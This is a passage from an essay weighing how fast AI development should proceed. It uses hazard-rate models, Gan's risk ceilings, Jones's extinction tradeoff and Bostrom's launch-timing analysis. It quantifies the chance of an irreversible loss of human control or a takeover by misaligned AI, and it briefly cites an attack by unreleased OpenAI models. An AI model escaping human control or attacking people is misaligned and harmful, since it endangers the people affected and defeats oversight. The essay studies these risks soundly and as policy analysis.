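A good outcome is also weak evidence that a risky decision was right. In the three-year example, a company that went straight to level 3 would see two quiet years 75 per cent of the time. It could then call the regulator's caution premature, even though full speed had an expected value of 0, compared with 2.1 for the cautious plan.

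Their point about learning is stronger, and it matches Amodei's view that extra time with the models of 2023 would have taught researchers little. But the pause would only have postponed the lessons that came from building better models, and its stated purpose was to prepare safeguards as well as to learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that allowing time for such preparation can be a separate reason for a speed limit, and say that their results still hold if a bad technology can become good over time. Whether the letter was premature therefore depends mostly on how much useful safety work people could have done in those six months, and we can't judge that from the absence of a disaster since then.

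The letter said that developers should build powerful systems only when confident that the effects will be positive, and that this confidence should increase with the size of the potential effects. This general principle is close to an adaptive speed limit. The regulator in the example similarly accepts a 33 per cent chance of danger at level 1, but only 20 per cent at level 2 and 11 per cent at level 3.

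## Whether going slower lowers the risk of catastrophe

Someone walking along a road under falling rocks should hurry, because the longer he stays there, the more likely a rock is to hit him. Hurrying doesn't help someone crossing a minefield, because the danger depends on how many steps she takes. Going slowly helps her only if she uses the time to look for mines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state hazards from step hazards in *Superintelligence* (2014). *State hazard* is the danger of being in a situation, such as having an AI model of a certain capability in use, and it builds up month by month. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a new situation, such as training a more capable model. In the simplest version, step hazard depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast.

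A hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazards of every month and every step gives a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − *e*^(−*H*).

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent. The probability is slightly below 12 per cent because a catastrophe can happen only once. An *H* of 1.386 gives a probability of 75 per cent.

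Suppose AI has to pass through three levels of capability before it reaches one where the danger ends. The state hazards at these levels are 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 a month, and each of the three advances has a step hazard of 0.05. If developers spend six months at each level, *H* is 0.21 + 0.15 = 0.36, and the probability of catastrophe is 30 per cent. If they spend a year at each level, the total state hazard doubles to 0.42, the step hazard stays the same, and the probability rises to 43 per cent. Stopping at the first level avoids all the step hazard, but the state hazard reaches 0.36 after six years, matching the total for the six-month schedule, and continues to accumulate.

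In this example, the slower route becomes safer only if something happens in the extra 18 months that reduces its hazards by more than 37 per cent overall. Safety research, better security or better laws could do this.

### Dangers at an unknown level

Environmental economists have a related problem, because nobody knows how much warming would trigger abrupt, irreversible climate change. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, modelled a policymaker who learns where such a threshold lies by watching how the climate responds in each period. In their simulations, the possibility of tipping lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. According to Wiskich (2019), their model treats each further rise in temperature that might cross the threshold as equally likely to do so.

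A skater on a frozen lake is in a similar position if the ice is equally likely to become too thin at any point within 100 metres of the shore. Going 30 metres out gives her a 30 per cent chance of falling through, however fast she skates. If she has already reached 20 metres, she knows that the ice behind her is sound, and going on to 30 metres carries a risk of one in eight. If the risk from AI likewise depends on how far capabilities advance, and any harm would be immediate, that is an argument for stopping at some level of capability rather than approaching it slowly.

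However, harm may be delayed. For example, the Greenland ice sheet may already have started an unstoppable melt that will take a long time to become obvious. Liski and Salanié studied a planner who may have set off a catastrophe without knowing it in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026). The *legacy* of the past is their term for the probability that a catastrophe is already under way.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and that crossing it triggers a catastrophe after a random delay averaging 12 months. Society has reached level 30 without a catastrophe. If it jumped there a moment ago, the legacy (the chance that a catastrophe has already been triggered and is still to come) is 30 per cent. If it climbed there steadily over the past two years, the legacy is about 16 per cent, and if it jumped there two years ago, about 5 per cent. The climb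 was equally likely to trigger a catastrophe in all three cases, but the longer society survives without one, the more confident it can be that none is coming.

What a planner should do about a large legacy depends on whether stepping back would limit the damage. Write *π* for the legacy, *h* for the chance that one more unit of progress sets off a catastrophe that is not yet under way, and *D* for the damage. *D*′ is the extra damage from being one unit further along when the catastrophe comes. Before discounting for the delay, the cost of going one unit further is

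(1 − *π*)·*h*·*D* + *π*·*D*′.

If *D* is 100 and *h* is 0.02, the cost is 2 when there is no legacy. If *D*′ is only 0.5, a legacy of one half lowers the cost to 1.25. The planner should then go further than she would without a legacy, because disaster is probably coming anyway and she may as well enjoy the benefits of progress until then. If *D*′ is 5, the same legacy raises the cost to 3.5, so she should be more careful.

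Liski and Salanié prove a version of each result and illustrate both with a pandemic that might overwhelm the health system. A government that cares mostly about the economy lets infections rise, and lets them rise further if it thinks the breakdown has probably begun. A government that cares mostly about lives imposes a strict lockdown and relaxes it as weeks pass without a breakdown. In their simulation of the second government, infections eventually return to the level at which the lockdown began.

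Applying this to AI is an inference. Rapid recent progress would leave a large legacy, which is a reason to hold back if weaker models or fewer users would reduce the harm from a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would be human extinction at any level of capability, *D*′ is zero and the model supports the fatalist's view.

In this model the planner gets no warning before the catastrophe. A warning would make speed matter much more. Suppose the skater hears the ice crack ten seconds after she passes the weak point, and can get back if she has gone no more than ten metres beyond it. At three metres a second she is already 30 metres past it, too far to get back, but at half a metre a second she is only five metres past it and can turn round. Small, well-spaced steps are therefore safer when warnings arrive late, as long as they arrive before the harm and retreat is possible.

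Real warnings are also hard to interpret. Tankov (2025) modelled climate policy with noisy evidence about whether the world has passed a tipping point, and found that the best policy alternates between strong and weak as the perceived danger changes. A government that paced AI according to its latest warnings might also have to tighten and loosen its limits several times.

### Why faster growth can be safer

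The world already has nuclear weapons, so it would keep running the risk of nuclear war even if technology stopped improving. Slowing down looks safest when such existing risks are ignored. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two reasons why faster technological progress can lower the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk in the short run.

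First, faster development can lower the risk because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If the risk is 0.2 per cent a year for a century and then disappears, the total probability of catastrophe is 18 per cent. Going through the same stages in half the time reduces it to under 10 per cent.

The second is that richer people are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may therefore rise as a society develops and then fall as it spends more on protection, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth would make people both richer and safer.

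The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the argument about wealth. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he argued that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. He also argued that it is unclear whether putting more people to work on safety would be enough, and that real governments may not do what is best. Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly accept the last point, since their 2024 version makes an exception for extreme policy failures.

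Their result has limited implications for AI because it also assumes that progress speeds up equally in every sector, including the technologies that protect people. Pacing would slow one technology, and its supporters hope that safety research will continue at full speed or faster. Someone can therefore accept that stagnation is dangerous and still want frontier AI to advance more slowly than other fields. Bostrom held a similar view of computer hardware. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, explains that he thought faster hardware progress was undesirable, largely because he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself.

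Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case in which an intermediate speed is safest. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they consider experiments whose danger grows more than in proportion to how fast people carry them out. Developers in a hurry might, for example, start the next experiment before they have understood the last. An invented example shows what follows. Suppose AI is ten units of capability away from a level where the danger ends. The state hazard is 0.01 a month, and advancing by *v* units a month adds a step hazard of 0.04*v*² a month. The journey takes 10/*v* months, so

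*H* = 0.1/*v* + 0.4*v*.

| Units of progress a month | Months needed | Total state hazard | Total step hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 33% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 39% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 57% |

This argument for pacing does not depend on any safety research being done. It assumes that the step hazard rises with the square of speed. If the step hazard were instead 0.04*v* a month, it would total 0.4 over the route at any speed, and the fastest route would be the safest. If it did rise with the square but there were no state hazard, the slowest route would be the safest. Nobody has measured how the danger of AI development changes with its speed.

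### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

The usual argument for pacing AI does rely on safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks how productive that research would have to be. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its computing power among its customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects against later models as well as the current one. The hazard each month is

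(state hazard + step hazard) × *e*^(−*S*),

so adding about 0.69 to *S* halves it.

A regulator wants to make two promises. The first is that the risk of catastrophe in any month will not exceed a set limit. The AI Futures Project has suggested such a limit, for example 1 per cent a month for each company, with outside assessors judging the risk. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, where 12 months represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

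Most of Gan's important numbers are judgements taken from the AI Futures Project. They describe the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and the first that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. A system of outside risk assessments and government limits would lower the chance to about 40 per cent.

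Gan uses these judgements to estimate how productive safety research is, treating the system of assessments as a one-year pause at the start. For such a pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, a month of safety research at its usual 5 per cent of computing power must remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The model therefore assumes that a year of safety research helps a great deal, so it can't be evidence for Amodei's claim that extra time would greatly reduce the risk. It can still show what follows if the claim is true, or only partly true.

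The central calculation has four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, so the hazard is about 57 times too high.
2. Bringing it down by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings, since 2 multiplied by itself 5.8 times is about 57.
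3. At the usual level of safety research, one halving takes about eight months. Putting all computing power into safety means using 20 times as much, but returns diminish and research goes only 2.74 times as fast. One halving then takes 2.9 months, and all of them take about 17.2.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months of full-speed development plus 12 months of delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value.

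If research productivity were only half the fitted value, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises. Even a target of 0.57 is too optimistic because it leaves no computing power for developing the final model.

Other forecasters think a catastrophe much less likely. Gan cites a group that gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 to 10 per cent. If the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion to the danger, the requirement stays at 0.57. But if the full-speed risk is 25 per cent and the ceiling stays at 0.0492, the same four steps give a requirement of about 0.35. Whether both promises are possible depends on how strict the ceiling is relative to the danger, and on a productivity that nobody has measured.

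### Learning first and catching up later

Gan also describes a policy that can keep both promises. For a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't make its models more capable. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of the year it has four times as much. It can then follow the full-speed path exactly one year behind, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half and spending the rest on safety.

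This policy works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. That threshold is 21 per cent higher than 0.57, mainly because the ceiling also has to cover the step hazard. At full pace, the step hazard doubles the danger of the last advance, so the company needs one more halving. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether some other policy would succeed.

At a research productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe. The risk at full speed is 75 per cent, but this is calculated at the higher, fitted productivity, so comparing the two figures slightly understates the policy's benefit. At the fitted productivity, the policy leaves a 2 per cent risk.

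Under this policy, customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. The loss is that small because services grow so fast that most of the five-year value comes after the 30 months. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, customers would wait four years and lose 43 per cent. A regulator who could be sure of the fitted productivity could choose a milder version with 7.5 months of learning, which would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 per cent and leave a risk of about 8 per cent.

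Learning first works because early knowledge still protects people from much stronger models. If half of that knowledge became useless as models grew stronger, learning first would work only if research were slightly more productive than the fitted value. The paper's model also assumes the danger ends when the final AI model arrives, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe.

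This policy also stops development for a year and then resumes at full speed, which is not what most supporters of pacing have in mind. Pausing at the start makes sense in the model because three-quarters of the full-speed danger comes in the last three months. At the start, the hazard still ahead is 1.386, and a month spent with the first model adds only about 0.002. A month's pause with the usual amount of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of the hazard ahead, for a net saving of about 0.11. The saving shrinks as models become more dangerous and less development remains. After month 15.9, such a pause adds more hazard than it removes.

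A later pause could still be better if stronger models made safety research more productive, as Bostrom argued in a 2026 paper on timing. Gan compared start dates for a one-year pause in which the company moves its capability research into safety. With the basic assumptions, pausing at once is best and reduces the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. Pausing at once is still best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the knowledge is also lost along the way, the best start is month 9.2, but waiting until then only reduces the risk from 30 to 27 per cent.

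A ceiling on the hazard can rule out the best start date for a pause. In that last case, with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, the pause has to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it begins earlier, the company learns too little that will still be useful at the end, and if it begins later, the hazard will already have exceeded the ceiling. With the original ceiling of 0.0492, no start date works.

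### Fixing the danger or fixing the dates

A regulator could instead set the shares of computing power that companies must give to customers and to safety research, leaving little for capability research. The dates of future advances would then be predictable, but the danger would depend on how well safety research worked. A hazard ceiling limits the danger each month but makes the length of the delay unpredictable. Gan likens this to the economist Martin Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities, in which fixing one leaves the other uncertain.

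The table shows how much each of four rules changes the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. Each rule delays progress by a year if the productivity of safety research equals its fitted value. Gan adjusts the danger of the models so that the risk at full speed is always 75 per cent.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | Research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares (7.7% for capability research, 25% for safety) | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
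| One-year pause, with capability research moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.5 | −4.9 |
| Using only models at least 21 months old for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Hazard ceiling | −10.5 | +20.1 | Final model never arrives |

Of these, the fixed shares are closest to pacing, and they do slightly better than the pause at the fitted productivity. They keep safety research at five times its usual share until the end, while the company that pauses returns to its usual share afterwards. If research is much less productive than that, the pause does better.

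The ceiling does badly here partly because the company in this comparison does no extra safety research until the hazard reaches the ceiling, which takes 13 months at full speed. Learning first, as described above, meets the same ceiling with far less total risk. But a company could obey the rule throughout and still be more likely than not to cause a catastrophe, since a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 per cent chance of one. If research has a quarter of its fitted productivity, meeting the ceiling delays progress by 52 months, and years of moderate danger add up to more risk than a short period of extreme danger.

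At half the fitted research productivity, the ceiling can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether Gan holds fixed the risk at full speed or the danger of the models. If the risk at full speed stays at 75 per cent, as in the table, the ceiling raises it to 82 per cent. If the danger of the models stays the same instead, the risk at full speed is 94 per cent and the ceiling lowers it to 88 per cent. Both versions miss the deadline by more than a year.

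The rule about older models is a form of waiting period. It does poorly because it slows progress most near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous. It would do better if safety research became much more productive at that stage, or if the danger continued after the final model arrived.

When safety research achieves nothing, the fixed shares raise the risk because the company spends longer at every dangerous level. The pause still lowers the risk slightly, because computing power keeps growing while the company waits with a fairly safe model, and the company then passes through the dangerous levels faster. A one-year pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard while it lasts and removes 0.201 later. This benefit depends on the step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, as in the example where it grows with the square of speed, the rush after a pause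 could be more dangerous than never having paused.

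## When the models recommend a halt or full speed

A middle speed is best when harm rises more steeply than benefit as speed increases. Otherwise, an extreme is best. The table gives an invented example of each case, with speed on a scale from 0 to 9. In both examples, each unit of speed adds a benefit of 10. Harm in the first is the square of the speed, so it rises more and more steeply. In the second, it is 28 times the square root of the speed, so it rises less and less steeply.

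| Speed | Benefit | Steepening harm | Net benefit | Levelling harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 28 | −18 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 56 | −16 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 63 | −13 |
| 9 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 84 | 6 |

If the harm steepens, speed 5 beats both extremes. If it levels off, full speed is best by a small margin, and the middle speeds are worse than stopping. If the estimate of 28 is raised to 32, full speed has a net benefit of −6, so a halt is best. When the harm levels off, then, a small change in the estimate switches the best choice from full speed to a halt, and no estimate makes a middle speed best.

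Harm from AI might level off if even slow progress soon gave terrorists all the help they needed to start a pandemic. Further progress would then bring more benefits but little more of that danger.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. People should carry on as long as

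risk per year × value of a year of life < growth per year,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the multiple is roughly 6. Another year of AI therefore costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption and brings 10 per cent, which is a good bargain. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they would pay more dollars to stay alive. Once the multiple reaches 10, they should stop.

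How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it is 1, the multiple rises so slowly that people should use AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and have run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If it is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, even the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12 per cent of consumption, so in all three cases they should never start.

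In this model, going slowly has no advantage if yearly growth and yearly risk both rise in proportion to the pace. The best plan is to use AI and then stop using it.

Jones also calculated the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking to get AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives this risk for three possible outcomes of AI.

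| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth is worth surprisingly little in the lower rows. When relative risk aversion is 2, a year of life at today's standard of living scores 6 and a year with unlimited consumption scores only 7. Even if people would otherwise never get richer, they should accept at most a one-in-seven risk, or 14 per cent, to gain that extra point. Ordinary growth will take them part of the way to 7 anyway, which lowers the cutoff to 7.1 per cent.

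Longer lives have no such ceiling. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and a person can weigh those extra years directly against the chance of dying in a catastrophe. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on medical gains than on wealth, unless extra wealth loses its value unusually slowly.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff. With relative risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen lives, because more is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 per cent, because all the later generations live longer too. Part of that increase comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which means longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. But even with a fixed number of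 births each year, someone who counted all future lives equally would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent to double everyone's lifespan.

These cutoffs compare using AI now with never using it. Jones points out that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and to apply the test once the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added that possibility to the model. The original results contained a programming error. In the corrected results from August 2025, a pause is best in some cases.

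### Losses without a limit

Jones can calculate a cutoff because extinction has a definite value in his model. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) considers what happens when nobody can say how bad the worst outcome would be.

Cost-benefit analysis can usually leave out extremely unlikely disasters, because their probabilities shrink faster than their damage grows. Suppose the smallest kind of disaster causes a loss of 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and each larger kind causes ten times the loss of the one before. If each kind is also fifty times less likely than the one before, their contributions to the expected loss are 0.1, 0.02, 0.004 and so on, and the total never exceeds 0.125. If each is only five times less likely, the contributions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, and the total grows without limit as larger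 disasters are included. Such a distribution has a *fat tail*. Most of the expected loss then comes from the worst disaster on the list, so the total depends heavily on where the list ends. It is 1.5 if the list ends at a loss of 1,000, and 25.5 if it ends at 10 million.

Weitzman thought climate change had a fat tail. He averaged 22 studies of how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and found roughly a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for effects such as methane escaping from thawing permafrost, he put the chance of more than 10°C at 5 per cent and of more than 20°C at 1 per cent. He called these figures wildly uncertain, which was part of his point, because people learn probabilities from experience and have no experience of a world 10°C warmer.

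If poverty also gets worse for people without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss can be infinite, a result that became known as the Dismal Theorem. Taken literally, it implies that society should give up almost everything for a tiny reduction in the risk. Weitzman did not take it literally, and limited the loss by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on saving a life. He concluded that this value, which nobody knows, could matter more to climate policy than the discount rate economists had been arguing about.

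Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. In his simplified version, the probability of ending up with consumption near a very low level *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, so a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite as long as relative risk aversion is below *k* + 2. For example, it is finite when *k* is 1.5 and risk aversion is 2.5, but infinite when *k* is 1 and risk aversion is 3.5.

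Nordhaus also thought the theorem's treatment of extreme poverty was unrealistic. It implies that society should spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, but real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous. He then looked for evidence of a sufficiently fat tail. The climates of the distant past put an upper limit on how strongly the world warms, and past economic disasters were not extreme enough to support the theorem. He still accepted that rare events are sometimes very important.

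His other objection matters most for choosing between policies, because the theorem does not include any policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much people spend on deflecting smaller ones, even if the largest ones account for nearly all of the expected loss.

In a 2011 symposium, Robert Pindyck argued that it makes little sense to treat an extra dollar as infinitely valuable to the poor. If its value is capped, the expected benefit of prevention is finite. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify spending more than a fat-tailed one, because it may give moderately bad outcomes a higher probability. Weitzman (2011) replied there that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particular form.

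None of the three was discussing AI, where an infinite expected loss would not be an argument for a halt. A world that halted AI would still run some risk of extinction, perhaps from a secret AI project or from an engineered pandemic that better AI could have prevented. If every policy has an infinite expected loss, the calculation cannot rank them. Ranking them requires a limit on the loss, and the result then depends on that limit. If going ahead brings benefits of 100 and adds one chance in a thousand of extinction, a halt is better when extinction would be a loss of more than 100,000. The size of that loss depends largely on whether it includes only the people now alive or also everyone who might have lived after them.

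### The cost of delay to people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the effects on people now alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a superintelligent AI that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares launching one to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play roulette is safe.

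In the simplest model, people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching it now would lengthen the average life unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33 per cent.

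People could also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent, another year of research lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die in that year, and each of them loses an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, which also comes to 2 points. Waiting will therefore soon stop being worthwhile. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

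| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when safety progress is moderate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and the work is soon done if it is very fast. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because most of those 1,400 years are a long way off. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and 1 per cent of it is removed each year, a discount rate of 3 per cent raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. It falls back to zero if life after the launch would also be twice as good.

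The death rate in these calculations is too high for short delays. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but ignores that most people are young. In fact, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would end those deaths at once, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. With a death rate of 0.76 per cent, the best wait in the 20 per cent, 10 per cent case is 11 years instead of 8 months. The true figure is somewhat lower because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but it is still several years.

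People also differ in how long they should want to wait. The old and the ill may not live to see a late launch, and those whose lives are hard have less to lose from a failed one. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would therefore make the best launch date earlier.

### Why a late pause might do more

In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom lets safety research speed up once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system and use it to help them. Suppose the system is five years away and research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system is ready, research removes risk at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first few months, then 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. Pausing for a year when the system is ready removes 43 per cent of the remaining risk, compared with 5 per cent for an extra year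 beforehand.

If a launch today would carry a risk of 20 per cent, the best pause is about nine months. If people could also speed up development, they should build the system immediately and then wait 1.3 years before launching it. The launch would still come 3.7 years earlier than if development had taken its course with no pause. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The policy is full speed followed by a short halt, with no period at an intermediate pace.

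Tests can make the launch date depend on what researchers find. When the initial risk in this scenario is unknown, adding tests lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because a run of good results makes further waiting pointless.

The advice to hurry and then pause depends on AI doing no harm before launch. In Gan's model, the danger builds up during development, so an early pause usually does better. Bostrom considers a milder version, in which the yearly death rate doubles once near-superintelligent systems exist, and the best pause falls from nine months to less than four. July's attack by unreleased OpenAI models suggests that some of the danger comes before launch. If that danger were large, hurrying to a nearly finished system would be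 a poor way to gain time for research.

### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside future generations and does not by itself support any policy. A critic in the LessWrong discussion said the paper assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. The critic added that besides years of healthy life, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the approach as the whole truth, but that it was one part of a complicated question and worth studying separately.

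In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström called the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That label fits the paper's advice to build the system quickly better than its advice to pause before using it.

Adding up years of life also ignores who gets them. Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. The simplest version of the model would then favour killing 97 people in every hundred so that the other three could live for 1,400 years each, because that makes 4,200 years of life instead of 4,000. A person might reasonably take that gamble with their own life but refuse to impose it on a society. Jones's model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and he accepts that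 people who see a difference may want lower cutoffs.

Counting future people changes the result far more. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk of launching AI against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year and a successful launch would end them. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, the deaths of individuals no longer count against delay, and the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.9 per cent. If that risk starts at 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this takes 29 years. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept a higher risk, so sharing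 safety techniques with them might only encourage them to launch sooner.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, accepts that delay harms people now alive, but still thinks a wiser civilisation would restrain AI considerably, especially as systems became very powerful. He argues that if humanity can survive only by slowing down, refusing to do so amounts to a plan to die. He puts most weight on being able to slow down if the evidence warrants it, and he expects that in some circumstances the harm from restraint could outweigh a substantial remaining risk. Bostrom's paper lists many ways a pause could backfire.

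### Which assumptions decide between the three

The table starts from a risk of 20 per cent, with research removing a tenth of it each year, and changes one of Bostrom's assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's simple model | 8 months |
| The yearly death rate is 0.76%, not 2.5% | 11 years |
| Research removes half of the risk each year | 2.6 years |
| Research achieves nothing | None |
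| A failed launch is as much worse than death as a successful one is better | 7 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, and other dangers are 0.1% a year | 29 years |

The case for full speed is strongest for someone who counts only people now alive, thinks many of them will die soon without AI, expects little from safety research, and regards death as the worst possible outcome. Someone has the most reason to favor a long halt if they give great weight to future people or fear something worse than death, and also expect safety research to make steady progress while development stops.

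The case for pacing also assumes that research makes quick gains with each new model and slower ones after that. Suppose developers build three models in turn, and the first four months that researchers spend with each one remove 30 per cent of the remaining risk. Each further four-month period with the same model removes only 5 per cent of what remains. Pausing for a year with the last model would remove 37 per cent of the risk, while spending four months with each of the three would remove 66 per cent. Going slowly throughout is then better than hurrying and pausing at the end, and better than stopping at the first model, where researchers would soon have little left to learn. Bostrom's figures for the finished system also show quick gains followed by slow ones, but his model does not include similar gains from earlier systems.

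## How fast is AI progressing, and in what units?

Models of pacing treat speed as a known quantity, such as units of capability per month. A government that wanted to enforce a particular speed would have to measure it, and there is no agreed way to do so. Researchers mostly use the length of tasks that AI can do, an index of test scores, how well models predict text, or the amount of computing power sold. In 2026 these measures conflicted on whether AI was speeding up.

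### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most of the tasks, METR times specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity as they do the work. Each model then tries every task six times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

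log odds of success = *a* − *b*·log₂(task length).

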